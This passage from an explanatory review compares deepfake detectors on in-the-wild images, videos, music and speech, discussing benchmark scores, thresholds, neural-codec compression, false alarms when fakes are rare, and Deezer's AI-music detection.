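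Training data seems to explain much of the companies' lead. Chandra and colleagues retrained the open detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The best video detector rose to 0.82 and the best audio detector to 0.92, close to the commercial scores. The image detectors hardly improved, but *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) later reached 81% accuracy on the images by reworking UFD's simple approach, compared with 61% for always answering "fake".

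### The 90% for human analysts

Chandra and colleagues also write that no commercial system matched human forensic analysts, whose accuracy they put at 90% or more without testing it. The head of the labelling team rechecked a tenth of the items and disagreed with the first label on 6.6% of the videos, 7.9% of the audio and 9% of the images. Because all three rates were below 10%, the researchers concluded that 90% accuracy should be achievable.

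Two labellers who follow the same rules can make the same mistake, so their agreement does not show that they were right. However, most of the disagreements were about whether to call an item "unknown". One labeller chose "real" and the other "fake" on at most 2.1% of items.

The analysts also had a different task from the detectors. They could search for the original picture, read fact-checks and compare a clip with the full speech it came from, and they dropped items they could not settle, while the detectors had only the file. The 90% is an estimate of how consistently trained people can research where a file came from, and it has little bearing on what people can notice by looking or listening.

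### Political deepfakes and difficult pictures

In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 232 images and 173 videos of political content that had spread on social media since 2018. Fact-checkers or news media had verified each one. The academic detectors reached an area under the curve of at most 0.75 for images and 0.74 for videos, and three detectors from a US government research programme generally did worse.

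About four in five of the videos were fake, so a program that always answers "fake" would score 81.5%. None of the three commercial video tools beat that. Accuracy is a bad guide here, though, as the number of videos each tool judged correctly makes clear (the counts are calculated from the published rates):

| Judge | Accuracy | Fakes caught, of 141 | Real videos accepted, of 32 | Balanced accuracy |
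|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "fake" | 81.5% | 141 | 0 | 50.0% |
| AI or Not | 75.1% | 117 | 13 | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 68.8% | 89 | 30 | 78.4% |
| Hive Moderation | 44.5% | 48 | 29 | 62.3% |

AI or Not and Hive Moderation were about equally good at telling real videos from fake ones, although their accuracy differed by 30 percentage points. Hive's tool tended not to label videos as fake. The paper wrongly describes it as tending to mistake real videos for fakes.

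GPT-5, a general-purpose model, did best of the four, but it may have used information it found online. Lin and colleagues note that paid models of this kind can search the web, and well-known political deepfakes often have published fact-checks.

The commercial tools did better on the images. The best of them, Reality Defender, caught about 94% of the fakes and accepted 28 of the 32 real pictures as real.

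A newer test used pictures chosen to be difficult. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, put 79 fake and 21 real images to 36 systems. The fakes included face swaps, frames from generated videos and real photographs with one small edited area, and most of the files were small and heavily compressed. The five commercial systems, at the thresholds their makers had set, did as follows:

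| System | Fakes caught | Real pictures flagged | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 98.7% | 14.3% | 0.979 |
| Reality Defender | 83.5% | 9.5% | 0.890 |
| TruthScan | 35.4% | 0% | 0.923 |
| Hive | 30.4% | 0% | 0.900 |
| Sightengine | 25.3% | 0% | 0.702 |

TruthScan and Hive generally scored fake pictures higher than real ones, but they missed about two-thirds of the fakes because their thresholds were too high for this material. Hive had caught about 81% of the fake political images in the test by Lin and colleagues. A customer who sees only the verdicts cannot tell whether a detector is catching most of the fakes or missing most of them.

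The zeros in the third column also don't show that a system never raises false alarms. A system that wrongly flags 13% of real pictures still has about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of 21.

Most of the 24 open detectors in this test did little better than guessing. DRCT, the best detector on the shared and rephotographed pictures in RRDataset, caught 35% of the fakes.

Frequent retraining may help with new generators. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe a detector from their company, BitMind, which runs a competition where some participants supply new fakes and others submit programs to catch them. They tested successive versions on media from generators absent from the oldest version's training data. The area under the curve rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. The company was testing its own product,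 but it has released its test software. It also reports beating the best commercial system on Deepfake-Eval-2024 (0.822 against 0.79 on video), but this comparison is weaker because the rival dated from December 2024 and BitMind's detector from April 2026.

### Music from new generators and from before 2010

*MUSEBENCH* is the broadest test of music detectors so far. It combines about 20,000 human recordings from YouTube and the music site Jamendo with the output of ten generators and edited copies of some of that output. Nine open detectors were trained on part of the collection, and two commercial ones, Ircam Amplify and Resemble AI, were tested unchanged. In the main tests, each detector analyzed ten seconds per track.

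When the test used the same generators as the training data, five neural networks that work on spectrograms had a balanced accuracy of about 99.5% or more. The peak detector from *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* reached 97.6%. Ircam Amplify missed 28.9% of the generated tracks. Resemble AI, whose main product detects fake speech, had a balanced accuracy of 46.9%, slightly worse than guessing, and flagged 70.8% of the human tracks. These figures imply that it flagged only about 65% of the generated ones.

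The researchers then left one generator at a time out of the training data. The best spectrogram networks often stayed above 95% on the omitted generator, but the peak detector missed many tracks from several of them, as the theory of spectral peaks predicts.

*MUSEBENCH* suggests that detectors carry over between some generators because those generators learned from the same music, but a shared decoder would explain this at least as well. MusicGen and MAGNeT trained on overlapping music catalogues, but both also use the neural codec Encodec, and the experiments with DAC showed that the position of the peaks does not depend on the training music. If the shared decoder is the reason, a detector trained on MusicGen has already trained on some of the traces that MAGNeT leaves, so holding MAGNeT out of the training data is an easier test than a truly new generator would be.

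The most worrying result is how often detectors flagged human music as synthetic. The researchers collected 8,672 tracks that musicians had uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, before any of these generators existed. The peak detector wrongly flagged 5.6% of them. AST, a transformer that was almost perfect on the main test, flagged 20.2%, and M5, a network that works on the raw waveform, flagged 24.2%. Every other detector in this part of the test flagged more than 40%. The networks had probably learned features of the training files, such as how YouTube or Jamendo compresses them, though nobody has tested this.

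That result changes how the tests on edited tracks look. The table gives the share of edited AI tracks that each detector missed, next to its false alarms on the old human recordings:

| Detector | Missed after MP3 | Missed after AAC | Missed after a change of pitch or tempo | Old human tracks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak detector | 12.3% | 7.7% | 93.6% | 5.6% |
| AST | 24.9% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 20.2% |
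| M5 | 15.2% | 1.9% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| ResNet18 with spectrograms | 0.9% | 0.1% | 11.3% | over 40% |

ResNet18 looks the most robust to compression, but the researchers edited only the AI tracks, so a detector that flags any unfamiliar file would also look robust. ResNet18 flagged many old human recordings, so its low miss rate may come partly from a tendency to label tracks as AI. Testing this would also require compressed copies of the human tracks.

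Ircam Amplify went the other way, missing 63.6% of AI tracks after MP3 compression.

### Repairing the peak detector

The peak detector's 93.6% figure arises because speeding up a recording multiplies every frequency by the same factor, which moves the peaks away from the frequencies the detector checks. People change the speed of music for many innocent reasons, such as fitting a song to a short video.

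Dugelay and colleagues, some of whom work at Deezer, tested how editing songs affects detection, using 5,000 songs from the generator Suno v5 and 5,000 human tracks. The peak detector was almost perfect on unedited songs. After random speed changes, its area under the curve fell to 0.745, and it caught fewer than 1% of the AI songs at its usual threshold.

To fix this, they redraw the spectrum on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Suppose a generator leaves peaks at 5,000 and 10,000 Hz and someone speeds the song up by 10%. The peaks move to 5,500 and 11,000 Hz, shifts of 500 and 1,000 Hz. On the logarithmic scale, both peaks move by the same distance, so the pattern keeps its shape. The new detector slides a stored copy of the pattern along the spectrum and scores the best match. The position of that match also gives the speed change, with an average error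 of about 0.0004 on a scale where 1 is the original speed.

After training on speed-changed songs, the detector reached 0.997 on altered songs from Suno v5 and 0.964 on altered songs from a version of Udio. It kept nearly all its accuracy on unedited Suno songs. When trained only on unedited songs, it still ranked altered Suno v5 songs well, reaching 0.986, but its usual threshold was wrong for them and it caught only about 58%.

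The remedy covers one kind of edit. Shifting a song's pitch without changing its length also smears the peaks. After this edit, the detector caught only about 16% of Suno v5 songs at its usual threshold, despite an area under the curve of 0.963. Retraining the detector for each new generator takes less than five minutes on an ordinary graphics card, but someone first has to collect the songs.

### Speech that has passed through a neural codec

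Phone and messaging services compress speech, and some now have neural codecs available, such as Google's Lyra, which is built for very slow connections. Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, ran real and fake speech from three collections through seven neural codecs and kept the original labels. They then tested seven published detectors. These are equal error rates, in per cent, for four of them on In-the-Wild, the collection of public figures' recordings:

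| Detector | Uncompressed | MP3, AAC or Opus, high quality | Neural codecs, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R-2B | 1.3 | 1.4 | 27.8 |
| MMS-300M | 2.5 | 2.5 | 38.4 |
| XLS-R-SLS | 7.5 | 9.2 | 25.4 |
| AASIST | 43.0 | 43.3 | 38.3 |

Ordinary high-quality compression barely affected the detectors. Neural codecs made the three good detectors unreliable, while AASIST was already performing too poorly to get much worse. On another collection, XLS-R-2B's error rate rose from 1.0% to 51.2%, which is no better than guessing.

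XLS-R-2B and MMS-300M were trained on data that included real speech passed through neural codecs and labelled "fake", to prepare them for speech generators that contain such codecs. Abdullah and colleagues argue that these detectors learned to treat the codec as the sign of a fake, and so reject genuine compressed speech. The detectors' equal error rates cannot confirm this, because they don't show whether the errors are on real or fake clips.

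Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, compressed only the real clips and measured the detector's errors, then did the same with only the fake ones. With the codecs DAC and Encodec at low data rates, most of the added errors came from compressing the real speech, which made it resemble fake speech. The detector was therefore more likely to mistake real speech for fake. With a third codec, X-Codec, most of the added errors came from compressing the fakes, which removed some of the traces that identified them and made the detector more likely to miss them.

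AASIST's equal error rate was 63.5% at the lowest rate of DAC. An equal error rate above 50% means the detector scores real clips as more suspicious than fake ones.

Neither study tested human listeners. Kim and colleagues measured quality with two programs and cite earlier work for the claim that neural codecs keep perceived quality high. At DAC's lowest rate, half a kilobit per second, the speech may well sound damaged, so a listener might also notice something wrong. Errors were smaller at higher rates, which matter more for everyday calls.

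Each team also tried to fix the problem. Abdullah and colleagues trained a detector to give a clip the same internal representation before and after compression. They report that the average error on speech compressed with neural codecs fell to 12.8%, from 28.7% for existing detectors. But compared with their own detector without the new training, nearly all of the gain came from one collection. On the In-the-Wild collection, the error on compressed speech stayed at about 23%, and the error on uncompressed speech rose from 8.3% to 18.0%. The new training also made the detector worse on one of two collections of speech from codec-based generators (31.3% error, against 21.8% without it).

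Kim and colleagues changed the codec instead. They added small trainable parts to DAC and trained them to preserve the information AASIST uses to tell real from fake. At the lowest bitrate, AASIST's error fell from 63.5% to 13.7%. The error of RawNet2, which was not used in the training, fell from 25.7% to 13.2%. The idea is promising, but the team trained and tested the codec only on ASVspoof 2019, the collection with the silence shortcut, so it may have learned to preserve the silences as well as the traces of synthesis. The codec would help only if the companies that run phone and messaging services adopted it.

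### When fakes are rare

Even a detector that keeps its laboratory accuracy will raise mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Müller and Choong measured 94.5% accuracy for their speech detector. Suppose it is equally accurate on real and fake calls, and it screens 1,000 calls, 10 of which are fake. It would catch 9 or 10 of the fakes but also flag about 54 of the 990 real calls, so about 85% of its alarms would be false.

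The same detector looks very different as the number of fakes changes:

| Fakes in 1,000 calls | Alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 472 | 94.5% |
| 100 | 144 | 94 | 66% |
| 10 | 64 | 9 | 15% |
| 1 | 56 | 1 | 2% |

The top row of the table represents a test with equal numbers of real and fake clips. A bank's telephone line is probably nearer the bottom, where fakes are rarer. The detector is still useful there, because a call it doesn't flag is almost certainly real. If 10 of 1,000 calls were fake, it would leave 936 calls unflagged, and on average fewer than one of those would be fake.

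Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more fakes. For half of the alarms in the third row to be correct, the detector would have to flag no more than about 1% of real calls. Few papers report how many fakes a detector catches at that setting, but Miyachi and Uys do. On the videos from Deepfake-Eval-2024, their detector caught 24% of the fakes at a threshold that flagged 1% of the real videos. Among 1,000 videos with 10 fakes, it would raise about 12 alarms, 2 of them correct, and miss 8 fakes.

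If a person checked the alarms, most of the remaining ones would still be false. Suppose someone with the average hit and false-alarm rates from the listening game hears the 64 flagged calls and makes mistakes unrelated to the detector's. The listener would clear about 35 of the real callers but also 3 of the fakes, leaving about 26 alarms, of which 7 are correct. Calling the supposed caller back on a known number would be a much better check than listening again.

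### Deezer's detector in use

Music streaming differs because AI tracks are common among new uploads. Deezer said in November 2025, in the same announcement as the Ipsos poll, that it was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, 34% of everything delivered to it. The company labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. According to a January 2026 Deezer statement cited by Dugelay and colleagues, the company had also stopped paying for up to 85% of AI music streams because they were fraudulent.

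The 34% figure comes from the detector itself, so it includes the detector's errors. *MUSEBENCH* notes that Deezer uses the peak detector's method. In the original tests, the peak detector wrongly flagged between 0.03% and 0.13% of real tracks, and in *MUSEBENCH* it flagged 5.6% of the old human recordings. Deezer's numbers imply about 147,000 new tracks a day. If the detector misses no AI tracks, a false-alarm rate of 0.13% would mean about 130 human tracks wrongly flagged every day. A rate of 5.6% would mean between 5,000 and 6,000, or roughly one in ten flagged tracks.

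The true false-alarm rate is probably much nearer the lower figure. The version tested in *MUSEBENCH* was trained on other data and analysed only ten seconds of each track, whereas Deezer can analyse whole songs and adjust the threshold to its own catalogue. But nobody seems to have independently measured false alarms on the music people upload to Deezer today.

A false alarm can damage a musician's income and reputation. Dugelay and colleagues therefore recommend that services treat a detector's score as one piece of evidence and leave the decision to a person. That person would need more evidence than the song itself, such as earlier drafts or the separate recorded parts, because listeners in Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment did no better than guessing on randomly paired songs. A peak detector has an advantage over a large neural network here because the service can show the musician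 which frequencies led to the result, and the musician can dispute it.

Songs that are partly human-made are harder to classify. A singer may record a real vocal over a generated backing track, or run a finished recording through a tool that contains a neural decoder. Either could leave peaks in the file, and a listener or the person deciding on royalties could not tell from the detector's yes or no how much of the song a human made.
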